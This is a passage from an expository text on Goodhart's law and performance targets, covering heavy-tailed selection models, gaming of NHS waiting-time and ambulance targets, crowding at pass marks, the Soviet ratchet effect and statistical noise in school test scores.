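These models concern people who respond to a reward, but a measure can also fail when a ruler only selects the highest scorers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error. They study how G changes as the ruler narrows the selection to those with the highest values of M.

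The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, as in the earlier formula for hospital death rates, stricter selection is inefficient but safe. The correlation between measure and goal within the top group fades, but extremely slowly. If extreme errors are somewhat more common and the goal has a maximum, the average goal can level off, after which stricter selection doesn't raise it further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

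Their strong version appears when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The average goal then rises at first and later falls as selection becomes stricter. Suppose that true quality lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability of an error of size x falls in proportion to x^−β. Among candidates of quality g who score above a high bar m, the average score is

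m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

With β = 5 and a bar of 4, the best candidates (g = 1) who pass score 5 on average, while the worst (g = 0) who pass score 5.33. A bad candidate needs a larger error to pass, and with a heavy tail, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. So among those who pass, a higher score is a sign of lower quality.

A high overall correlation between measure and goal protects against this less than one might expect. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough calculation suggests that selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

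"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. If the error is independent of the goal, even the most extreme selection only brings the average goal back to what a random choice would give. The average can fall below that only if the error depends on the goal. In an example constructed by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected goal falls without limit.

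Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine this dependence further in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They reserve "strong" for cases where selection drives the goal towards its minimum, so the heavy-tailed case with independent errors counts only as weak. If goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the goal even when the two are related. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low values of the goal, and selection pushes the goal towards zero, faster when the tail is lighter. The ruler therefore cannot judge the danger from the weight of the tail alone, and also needs to know whose errors are large.

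In government, gaming could easily produce this kind of dependence, because the hospital with the longest waits has the most to gain from falsifying them. Neither paper establishes whether the errors in public indicators have heavy tails, which is an empirical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with users' true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidate settings, the one with the best measured result scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available scored 56,539. They present this as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about practice.

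### Whether targets make honest people cheat

In the teacher model, m stays the same whatever the reward. Bevan and Hood argue that a regime of targets can also change people's motives. Their four types, which include saints and honest triers, extend Julian Le Grand's division of public servants into public-spirited "knights" and self-interested "knaves". St George's Healthcare NHS Trust behaved like a saint in 2000, when it twice drew attention to failures in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. The Bristol Royal Infirmary was an honest trier because it did not try to hide evidence of its high death rate in children's heart surgery.

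The other two types do game targets. Reactive gamers broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity, like the general practices that stopped taking advance bookings. Rational maniacs do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. Harold Shipman, the extreme example, was a general practitioner who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and could apparently stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion.

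Bevan and Hood compare the spread of gaming among honest managers to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. They cite Joseph Berliner's observation that the Soviet Union had "heroic periods" when many people gave planners correct information, but these were exceptional.

If they are right, the losses in the teacher model are too small. Suppose a reward of 0.5 also makes the teacher care less about the work, so that m falls from 1 to 0.75. Untested work then drops to 0.17 instead of 0.33, and the value of her teaching drops to 1.67 instead of 2.33.

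There is little evidence that targets change managers' motives. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, the share of organisations that gamed ranges from 7 per cent, which deliberately misreported waiting lists, to 33 per cent, which "corrected" ambulance times. They conclude that a significant minority gamed and that the ratings seem to have made that minority larger. But they admit that they cannot estimate how many organisations belonged to each type, because cases of gaming came to light haphazardly. The two percentages come from different kinds of organisation and different indicators, so they can't show a trend. No one measured motives either, so a manager who starts to game when a target arrives may have been a reactive gamer all along, willing to game but with nothing to gain from it before.

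Some details point the other way. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had adjusted their waiting lists, and four of them had identified the problem themselves. By 2001, when the star ratings were only beginning, three of the nine had been making the adjustments for about three years or more, so the ratings cannot have started the practice there. Harrad's evidence to MPs was the kind of disclosure that Bevan and Hood expect from a saint. But a member of the committee recalled junior health staff in Bristol saying that their seniors were too afraid to challenge the system. Such fear could keep a problem hidden without making anyone cheat.

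To test the claim properly, auditors would have to check the same organisations' records before and after a target began to carry serious consequences, and compare them with the records of similar organisations that faced no such consequences. Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because output distortion can occur even when staff are honest. The teacher in the model cares about her pupils and never falsifies a score, but she still neglects work the tests don't measure.

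## Targets and crowding at the cut-off

A target can distort measured as well as unmeasured work, because a cut-off makes some results count for much more than others. If an education authority judges a school by the share of pupils who pass a test, the school gains when a pupil moves from just below the pass mark to just above it, but not when a pupil improves by the same amount and still fails.

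### Near misses and lost causes

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and each pupil's score varies around her usual level along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The teacher has spare time to raise one pupil's usual level by 5 points. How much this raises the expected number of passes depends on where that pupil starts.

| Usual level | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help | Gain in expected passes |
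|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 50 | 2% | 16% | 0.14 |
| 55 | 16% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 60 | 50% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 70 | 98% | 100% | 0.02 |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Every pupil in the table learns the same amount. But helping the pupil at 55 adds 16 times as many expected passes as helping the one at 70, and more than 200 times as many as helping the one at 40. If the authority judged the school by its average score, the teacher would have no such reason to prefer one pupil to another.

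For a small rise of e points, the gain in expected passes is approximately

e × φ((s − c) / σ) / σ,

where s is the pupil's usual level, c is the pass mark, σ is the standard deviation of her scores and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The gain is greatest at the pass mark and falls away on both sides, faster when scores are more predictable. With a σ of 2 instead of 5, five extra points for the pupil at 50 would add 0.006 expected passes instead of 0.14. A teacher who can predict results well, for example from practice tests, therefore has reason to concentrate on fewer pupils.

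Schools in Chicago seem to have focused on pupils near the cut-off. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied the city's test scores around two reforms that held schools to proficiency standards, a district scheme of 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention accordingly, so the pattern is probably not just a result of the weakest pupils being harder to help.

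English health targets usually had two cut-offs. One applied to the patient, such as eight minutes for an ambulance or four hours in an emergency department, and influenced which patients staff hurried to treat. The other applied to the organisation, such as 75 per cent of calls, and influenced when managers could stop trying. Bevan and Hood point out that such a target can penalise an excellent organisation that has a few failures and reward a mediocre one. For example, if the target is 95 per cent within four hours, a hospital fails if it deals with 94 per cent of its emergency patients within an hour and the other 6 per cent in five hours, but passes if it keeps every patient for 3 hours and 55 minutes.

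Bird and colleagues observe that a target of 100 per cent becomes irrelevant to an organisation after its first failure. If a hospital must let no patient wait more than four hours, it misses the target as soon as one patient waits longer. Preventing the last few failures also tends to take a disproportionate amount of money and staff time. They recommend a target such as 95 per cent instead, which a hospital can still meet after a bad night.

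Chance matters too, especially in small organisations. Bird and colleagues warn against applying a national target, such as 75 per cent of pupils reaching a literacy standard, to a single class of 30. The class needs 23 passes. If each pupil independently has a 75 per cent chance of passing, the class will miss the target almost half the time, even though its expected pass rate equals the national target. To be 99 per cent confident of reaching the target, the class needs an expected pass rate close to 90 per cent. For all 600,000 children of that age in the country, about 75.1 per cent would be enough. A teacher who cannot honestly reach 90 per cent therefore depends partly on luck, and changing one or two marks may be enough to meet the target.

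### Estimating the excess at a cut-off

Economists call the surplus of results on the passing side of a cut-off *excess mass*. To estimate it, they set aside the results near the cut-off, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and use the curve to predict how many results would have fallen near the cut-off without the target. The numbers below are for an invented emergency department with a four-hour limit.

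| Time in the department | Patients predicted by the curve | Patients in the records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3½ hours | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| 3½ to 4 hours | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| 4 to 4½ hours | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| 4½ to 5 hours | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| 5 to 5½ hours | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 5½ to 6 hours | 20 | 20 | 0 |

There are 100 more patients than expected before four hours and 100 fewer after it. According to the curve, 200 patients would have exceeded the limit, so the target appears to have brought half of them under it.

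Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied this method to the real four-hour target. They sorted patients into 10-minute bands and fitted the equation

c = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w² + … + β₁₀w¹⁰ + γ + u,

where c is the number of patients in a band, w is the band's waiting time and u is random error. The term γ takes a separate value for each band between 180 and 400 minutes and is zero elsewhere. It absorbs whatever the target did in that window, so that only the bands outside the window determine the curve. Gruber and colleagues chose 180 minutes by looking for the point where the distribution changes sharply. They then moved the upper end until the surplus before four hours equalled the shortage after it.

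The method assumes that the target leaves waits outside the window unchanged and that a smooth curve closely approximates what would have happened inside it without the target. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate measures only how many records moved. In the invented department, doctors might have treated 100 patients sooner, a clerk might have entered 100 false times, or staff might have wheeled 100 patients into a corridor and counted them as admitted. All three would produce the same table, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what happened to the patients.

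### Ambulances and the eight-minute spike

If staff record ambulance times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response times increase, with some random variation. Inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of English ambulance trusts, and in some of them the number of responses spiked at 8 minutes and then dropped suddenly. Bevan and Hood take this as a strong sign that staff had reclassified responses of 8 to 9 minutes as quicker ones.

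That reading is more convincing for ambulances than for many other services. A crew cannot control a journey to within a few seconds, so faster driving or better-placed vehicles should also produce more arrivals at 5, 6 and 7 minutes. Rounding can also make times bunch at 8 minutes, but it should then produce similar bunches at 7 and 9, as in the service whose times bunched at every whole minute.

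A smooth distribution can also contain manipulated figures. Bird and colleagues report that ambulance services started the clock at different points: when the caller rang, when someone answered, when staff had classified the call, or when they sent the ambulance. Starting the clock later shortens every recorded time without creating a spike. Services could also change which calls they classified as life-threatening. Bird and colleagues say that some appear to have manipulated the indicator in both ways without improving the service. Even without manipulation, the classification could harm patients. Bevan and Hood cite evidence that the rules sometimes gave people in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases in the top category.

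Trusts also crowded at the cut-off set for the whole organisation. The target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts still managed only 40 per cent. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust managed nearly 70 per cent. But Bevan and Hood report that trusts aimed to reach 75 per cent and not to exceed it. They also report strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. Such a move would bring more people within 8 minutes of an ambulance, but rural patients would wait longer and the trust would find it hard to go far beyond 75 per cent.

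The rise from 40 to 70 per cent is a comparison over time, so it cannot separate the effect of the target from the effects of other changes, including NHS funding. The evidence of false entries does not have this weakness because it comes from inspecting the records. It shows that part of the reported improvement in some trusts was false, although ambulances still got faster after allowing for the false entries.

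### Four hours in emergency departments

Emergency department staff largely decide when patients leave, so a spike in departures just before the four-hour limit could result from real efforts to meet it as well as from false entries.

The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, although more people were using the service. Bevan and Hood quote these figures from the National Audit Office, which also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

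In 2004/05, the official figure was 96 per cent, but 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported a stay within the target time. There was already a gap two years earlier, when 139 of 158 hospital trusts had officially reached 90 per cent, while 69 per cent of patients reported a stay within that time. If the two surveys are comparable, the share of patients reporting a short stay rose by 8 percentage points, which false entries by hospital staff can't explain. The surveys therefore suggest a real improvement, despite the persistent discrepancy with the official figures.

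Some of the improvement may have lasted only while the government was measuring performance. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period. Inspectors found that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to get emergency patients into a bed, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Bevan and Hood cite these examples from surveys and inspections, which show that the practices existed but not how many patients they affected.

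#### Did the target save lives?

Gruber and colleagues used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The star ratings had ended long before, but hospitals faced fines. They had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours, and a hospital that missed this target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer, more than twice what it earned from an average visit.

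The records had a very large spike at four hours. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened the average stay by 21 minutes for patients inside the study's window, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer. To look for falsified times, they checked the last digits of the recorded minutes, which should be about equally common in honest records. The pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of visits. They also point out that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12 and were exposed to fines and public criticism, which would be odd if managers could easily change the times. Neither argument rules out that a hospital moved a patient to an unsuitable bed at 3 hours and 50 minutes and recorded the time correctly.

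The target raised the probability of admission to hospital by 4.6 percentage points, but Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in the length of hospital stays or the number of procedures. They conclude that many of the extra admissions were placeholders that stopped the clock. The government still paid for them, and the cost of inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent.

Yet fewer patients died. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, among patients affected by the target.

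The calculation has to allow for the fact that patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving them to an earlier time changes the average there even if the target affects nobody's health. In the invented department, 320 patients left between three and four hours, of whom 220 would have left then anyway and 100 would have stayed longer. Suppose that without the target, 2 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second would have died. The expected death rate for the combined group is then

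(220 × 2% + 100 × 4%) / 320 = 2.6%.

If only 2.3 per cent actually die, the method attributes the difference to the target.

This works only if the patients who moved were typical of everyone who would have stayed beyond four hours. If staff hurried the healthier ones and left the sicker ones to wait, the expected rate would be too high and the target would seem to save lives when it did not. Gruber and colleagues tested for this with characteristics that treatment cannot change. The patients who moved did not differ in age or in how often they arrived by ambulance. Their earlier medical history was slightly worse, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. Predicted mortality, which combines these characteristics, showed no significant selection. Staff may still have chosen patients by something not in the records, but a department typically had only three or four patients approaching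 the limit at once and a similar number of doctors, which left little room for choice.

Two further comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, prevented the deaths. Patients with more dangerous diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger increase in admissions. On days when the wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions, yet its effect on deaths was about the same. The benefit shrank with time, and after a year the fall in deaths was 3 per cent.

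The same data contain direct evidence that doctors gave priority to patients close to the four-hour limit. When there were many such patients, new arrivals who would probably need three to four hours themselves waited longer, especially those most likely to end up near the limit. Gruber and colleagues found no such effect on patients they expected to leave within three hours, which supports their assumption that the target changed little outside the window.

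These results show what would happen if the government removed the four-hour limit overnight and hospitals kept the same staff, computers and budget. They don't show what the target achieved when it began, because no systematic data on waits exist from before 2004. The clock also started only when a patient entered the department, so the data would not include time spent in an ambulance outside.

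#### A search for side effects

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman examined data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006, during the target's early years. They looked for output distortion, which they call effort substitution, and for results that only appeared to be better. They found dramatic reductions in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted.

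Kelman and Friedman's study covers every trust, so it is a better guide to the country as a whole than a collection of scandals, but its averages can hide local abuses. Its hospital data may also omit the time patients spent waiting in ambulances or on trolleys in hallways. Their result and Bevan and Hood's examples can both be right if the abuses were real but too few to affect national figures.

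This and the findings on deaths make it hard to argue that the four-hour target did more harm than good. Gruber and colleagues did find that the target distorted medical decisions, with hospitals admitting some patients mainly to end the measured wait. They estimate that the policy cost about $43,000 for each year of life saved, assuming that it affected deaths for only one year. That is near the top of the range that Britain normally considers worth paying.

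### Waiting lists on either side of the border

The strongest evidence that targets with sanctions shorten waits comes from comparing England with the other three UK countries. By March 2003, recorded waits of more than 12 months were far rarer in England than in the other three, but one year's figures are weak evidence that the targets caused the difference. Waits might have been falling faster in England even without the targets, or its hospitals might have counted patients differently.

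Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, examined both possibilities by comparing England with Scotland from 1997 to 2004. Until devolution in 1999 the two countries had broadly the same policy. England then set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and planned to lower it by three months every year, and managers who failed could lose their jobs. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee without comparable sanctions. The estimated effect of the English regime is

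(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

Anything that affected both countries equally drops out of this difference.

Comparing the lists was difficult because official Scottish figures left out patients with an "availability status code". Hospitals gave these codes to, for example, people who had postponed treatment or whose treatment doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 the codes covered 28 per cent of the roughly 109,000 people waiting. When these patients were left out, hardly anyone in Scotland appeared to wait more than 12 months, so Scotland seemed to meet its guarantee, but it clearly did not when they were counted. English hospitals counted many such patients but reset the waiting time to zero for those who turned down a date or did not turn up. The figure of 10 per cent waiting more than 12 months in Scotland in March 2003 presumably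 includes patients with codes.

Propper and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three sets of data: the lists with the coded patients, the lists without them, and records of patients admitted to hospital. With all three, waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The share of people waiting more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. On the more cautious estimates, this was a fall of about 20 per cent from the 1997 level, compared with falls of 35 per cent for waits of over nine months and 60 per cent for waits of over a year.

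The admission records are particularly useful because neither government used them to check whether hospitals had met their targets, so staff had less reason to falsify them. Waits fell more at nine and twelve months, as one would expect from a cut-off, but six-month waits also fell. A hospital trying only to meet the nine-month limit for March 2004 could have ignored patients who had waited six or seven months. Some hospitals may have been preparing for the six-month limit, which the government had already announced for 2005.

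The comparison involves only two countries, so anything else that changed in England alone after 2000 could be mistaken for an effect of the targets. When Propper and colleagues allowed for health spending or staff numbers, most of the estimated effects shrank but did not disappear. On two of the three measures, waits in Scotland got significantly longer in 2001 and 2002, so part of England's advantage comes from waits worsening in Scotland. The method also cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions, because England introduced them together.

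That study also could not test for side effects. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, used the same comparison to look for them and found that English hospitals had shortened waits without neglecting less closely monitored work or sending patients home in worse health. This finding seriously challenges the view that targets merely move the damage elsewhere. It does not contradict the Bristol Eye Hospital evidence, because a patient who loses her sight while waiting for a follow-up appointment may never be admitted, and in that case she would not be counted in measures of patients' health on leaving hospital.

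Comparing England with Wales is a better test of what sanctions add. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, note that the two countries had similar policies, hospital structures and resources before 2001, and that the main difference afterwards was what happened to hospitals that missed their waiting-list targets. English managers risked public shame and dismissal, while people in Wales believed that failure would bring extra money. By 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an account of Bevan's research published by his own university, LSE. Scotland later strengthened accountability for its targets and caught up with England, which makes it less likely that a permanent difference between the countries caused the original gap.

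LSE concludes that sanctions work where a target measures something important that organisations cannot easily manipulate, and gives waiting times and ambulance response times as examples. Ambulance response times are an odd example, given the "corrected" times. The record fits the weaker claim that such targets can produce real improvement even though some organisations manipulate them.

#### The 18-week standard

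A later target required at least 92 per cent of the patients on a hospital trust's waiting list to have waited less than 18 weeks since referral. *Targets*, an editorial by Edwards and Black in a medical journal, describes a study of this target by Quinn (2023) that covers 2015 to 2020. Quinn found a spike in the number of trusts at the 92 per cent threshold, and evidence that some trusts had chosen patients according to the target instead of clinical need.

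There is no medical reason for trusts to cluster at 92 per cent, so the target is by far the most likely cause of the spike. But the spike alone does not show how trusts arrived at that figure. Some may have worked hard to reach it, others may have let better performance slip, and others may have removed patients from their lists. Each would affect patients differently.

The standard gave hospitals little reason to help those who had waited longest. Treating someone who has waited 50 weeks removes one failure from the list, the same as treating someone who has waited 19. Edwards and Black warn that patients who pass 18 weeks may then wait much longer, because further delay does not affect the reported figure. They add that hospitals with no chance of meeting the standard may direct their efforts elsewhere.

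That warning is relevant again because the government promised in January 2025 to restore the 92 per cent standard by March 2029, and NHS England began to publish league tables of hospital trusts in September 2025. Because most trusts were then far below 92 per cent, crowding, if it returns, is likely to appear first at the interim levels that trusts must reach on the way.

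## Measures of change, moving baselines and noise

A hospital that starts far below a national target can improve every year and still miss it, while one that already meets the target passes without doing anything new. Judging each hospital against its own past seems fairer, because much of the difference between the two comes from factors their managers can't control, such as the health of the local population.

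Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, describe three measures that American states have used to judge schools. The *level* is the average test score in a grade. The *change* is the difference between this year's fourth-grade average and last year's, so it compares different children. The *gain* compares this year's fourth-grade scores with the same children's scores in third grade. Levels favour schools in wealthy districts. The other two measures remove much of that advantage but not all of it, since pupils in North Carolina with more educated parents started with higher scores and also gained more each year.

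Measuring gains also gives teachers a reason to help every pupil, not only those near a pass mark. But measures of improvement can punish success, depend on a starting value that somebody may have distorted, and are heavily affected by chance.

### The ratchet effect

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that a planner usually knows less than a factory's managers about what the factory could produce. The planner therefore relies on last year's output and raises the target after a good year. The managers can foresee this, so they have reason to hold output back. Nove (1958), quoted by Bevan and Hood, wrote in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent, "but never 125 per cent".

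Suppose a Soviet factory director has a plan of 100 units and could make 125. He gets a bonus each year he beats the plan, and each year's output becomes the next year's plan. If he makes 125 units in the first year, he earns one bonus and then faces a plan he cannot beat. If he instead raises output by 5 units a year, he earns five bonuses.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned this choice into a mathematical model. In a simple form, the planner sets each new target by the rule

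new target = old target + routine increase + λ × (output − old target),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of any excess that the planner builds into the next target. The manager receives b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it.

An extra unit this year earns him b. It also raises next year's target by λ, the target after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on in shrinking steps. If he expects to stay indefinitely and discounts future money at a yearly rate r, these later losses add up to b × λ / (r + λ). The reward that remains for the extra unit is

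b × r / (r + λ),

and he stops adding output when another unit would cost him more than that. With λ = 0.5 and r = 10 per cent, only a sixth of the advertised reward is left. The planner could restore the full incentive by making the bonus six times as large, but would need to know how the manager values the future.

The ratchet weakens when the manager expects to leave, because somebody else will then face the higher targets. With the same numbers, the remaining share of the reward is:

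| Years he expects to stay after this one | Share of the reward left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 24% |
| Indefinitely | 17% |

#### Evidence from schools and firms

A manager with an indefinite time horizon holds back by the same amount every year, which makes the ratchet hard to detect. An outsider sees steady output and cannot easily tell whether the manager is holding back or the target is badly set for some other reason. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, avoided this problem by comparing schools with different time horizons.

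From 1996, North Carolina paid a bonus to all the teachers and the principal of a school if its test scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. A strong result in grade five therefore raised the target for grade six. Staff at a school that continued to grade eight had less reason to do their best in grade five, because they would have to meet the higher target themselves. If a school ended at grade five, the higher target applied to another school.

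Macartney compared the two kinds of school before and after the scheme began, then compared the difference in grade five with the difference in grade four. This removes permanent differences between the schools and any trend that affected both grades equally. In his 2015 draft, grade-five scores were 4.7 to 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation higher in the schools that ended at grade five. The gap was similar when the comparison schools ended at grade six. These effects are substantial, given that other research puts the contribution of teachers at 8 to 15 per cent of a standard deviation. He attributes more than half of the gap to teachers' effort and the rest to principals moving their better teachers between grades.

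The study measures scores, so it cannot show what the extra effort consisted of. Teachers in the schools that ended at grade five may have taught better or drilled their pupils harder for the last test that would count for them. If they drilled harder, pupils elsewhere lost less than the gap in scores suggests.

A target that rises after good results is not proof of a ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that firms raised targets after good performance. But managers who had done well found their next target easier, the opposite of what a ratchet would produce, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. Macartney's model suggests how this can happen. If good teaching this year raises next year's scores by as much as it raises next year's target, the school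 loses nothing by doing well. The harm comes only from the part of the target increase that exceeds what the organisation can now achieve without extra effort.

Workers may also escape a ratchet if they can change employers. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Participants restricted their output substantially without labour market competition, but hardly at all with it. This may help explain why the best-known examples come from Soviet factories, whose directors had only one planner to work for. It also suggests that public services with a single employer are more exposed to the ratchet effect than most firms, although the experiment did not test that.

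### The starting value

Improvement is measured as the difference between a baseline and a later score, so a manager can show as much improvement by lowering the baseline as by raising the later score. Lowering the baseline may also be easier, since it is often measured before anyone's job depends on it.

Suppose a prison has 200 assaults every year and its governor must reduce the recorded number by a quarter. If staff record nine in ten assaults in the first year and six in ten in the next, the figure drops by a third, from 180 to 120, and the prison beats its target even though the number of assaults hasn't changed. Staff can do this without inventing anything, by recording every scuffle at first and later insisting on proof. Bird and colleagues warn that if a prison counts only "proven" assaults, its staff can lower the figure by not investigating.

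In one documented case, Soviet statisticians changed how they measured grain harvests without acknowledging it. They had measured the crop in the barn, but switched to measuring the crop still standing in the field, which includes grain that farms lose before storage. The earlier figures were no longer a comparable baseline, so growth calculated from them partly reflected the change of method.

New products cause a related difficulty because they have no earlier value. CIA analysts concluded that the official Soviet indexes overstated growth because they included disguised price rises when factories introduced new products. If a factory replaced an old machine with a slightly altered one at a much higher price, the price increase could count as extra output. The analysts thought the problem was particularly severe in machinery, where products were complex and varied, which would have made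 it hard to judge how much better a new model was.

A false baseline can hurt an honest successor too. If cheating has inflated pupils' scores and an authority judges their next teacher by their gains, it measures those gains from the inflated scores, and she can appear to have taught them nothing. Kane and Staiger cite an investigation in Chicago by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who looked for suspicious patterns of identical answers combined with sudden rises and later falls in scores. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating affected 4 to 5 per cent of classroom scores in elementary schools.

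Managers can also influence the baseline by negotiating. Bevan and Hood cite Oliver James's claim that some of the Labour government's targets after 1998 were undemanding because of gaming when they were set. Bird and colleagues recommend stating a target's starting level, the period that level comes from and how precise it is. This would expose a later change of definition, but it would not show whether staff had recorded everything they could find in the first year.

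### How much of a year's change is chance

The baseline can mislead even when everyone is honest, because it may have been a bad year by chance. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) measured how much this affects schools, using the scores of nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils in grades three to five.

They treat a school's score in a given year as the sum of a fixed part, a part that changes but carries its changes forward, and a part that lasts only one year. The one-year part includes luck in which children happen to be in the grade, and also events such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside during the test. A lucky year raises this year's change and lowers next year's by the same amount. If all change were temporary, the correlation between one year's change and the next would therefore be −0.5, and if all of it lasted, the correlation would be zero. In between,

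temporary share of the variance = −2 × correlation.

For fourth-grade mathematics the correlation was −0.37, so about 74 per cent of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. For yearly changes in the average gain the correlation was −0.45, so 90 per cent of the variance was temporary.

The next table gives their estimates for reading and mathematics combined. The smallest fifth of schools averaged 28 tested pupils per grade, and the largest fifth averaged 104.

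| Temporary share of the variance in | Smallest fifth | Middle fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of scores | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Average gain per pupil | 58% | 49% | 29% |
| Change from last year | 79% | 73% | 73% |

Measures of change are fairer than measures of level but much less reliable. Schools show large, lasting differences in level, partly because they serve different families. They differ much less in how fast they improve, but the scores still contain luck. Yearly changes aren't much more reliable for larger schools, because these schools have less luck in their scores but also differ less from one another in lasting improvement. Even lasting improvement isn't necessarily the school's doing, since it could come from a permanent change in the neighbourhood.

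Combining adjacent grades can make temporary changes in a school's average look lasting, because an unusually able fourth grade becomes next year's fifth grade and the school counts the same children twice. When Kane and Staiger combined grades four and five, the correlation between successive changes moved to about −0.15, which would suggest, misleadingly, that only 30 per cent of the change was temporary.

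Noise also makes it hard to learn which methods work. In 1999, the Provincetown district showed the greatest improvement in Massachusetts, although fewer than 30 pupils had taken the test. The *Boston Globe* published a long article on how the district's schools had changed their teaching. In North Carolina, where the state honoured the 25 schools with the best growth each year, 101 awards went to 90 different schools. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to have won an award as the largest tenth, although the two groups' average gains were not significantly different.

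The difficulty also arises in prisons. Bird and colleagues consider a prison service that carries out 6,000 random drug tests a year, with 15 per cent of prisoners testing positive for opiates. If the service reduced that share to 13.5 per cent, it would have only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of detecting the fall by comparing one year with the next.

### The best year so far

Under some rules, this noise makes failure almost certain. Bird and colleagues criticise a rule that an organisation must always beat its current target or its current performance, whichever is better, which in effect requires each year to be its best yet.

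Suppose an organisation's true performance never changes and each year's luck is independent. After n years, each is equally likely to have had the best result, so the chance that year n beats all the earlier ones is 1/n.

| Year | Chance of success that year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |

The chance of succeeding in every year from the second to the fifth is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 120. An inspector who did not know this would see an organisation that did well at first and then stagnated. The rule also makes a lucky year risky, because the organisation may wait a long time for another one like it. Noise therefore adds to the ratchet effect by giving a manager who is having an unexpectedly good year a reason to postpone some of the results.

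Organisations that are really improving are more likely to meet a target for change, but they often still miss it. The first versions of the No Child Left Behind law, which the House and Senate passed in 2001, required schools to raise their reading and mathematics scores every year. Kane and Staiger tested this rule on North Carolina between 1994 and 1999, when the share of pupils proficient in mathematics rose from 55 to 70 per cent and the share proficient in reading from 61 to 70 per cent. Only 11 per cent of schools improved in mathematics five years running. Over 98 per cent of elementary schools in the state, which many others envied, would have failed the rule because they did not improve in both subjects every year. Congress rewrote the provision after an early analysis of this kind.

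The 11 per cent is still far more than chance alone would produce. Six annual results can fall in 720 orders, and only one of those has each result better than the one before. Schools in North Carolina were clearly improving, yet the rule would have punished nearly all of them.

### Past results or one target for all

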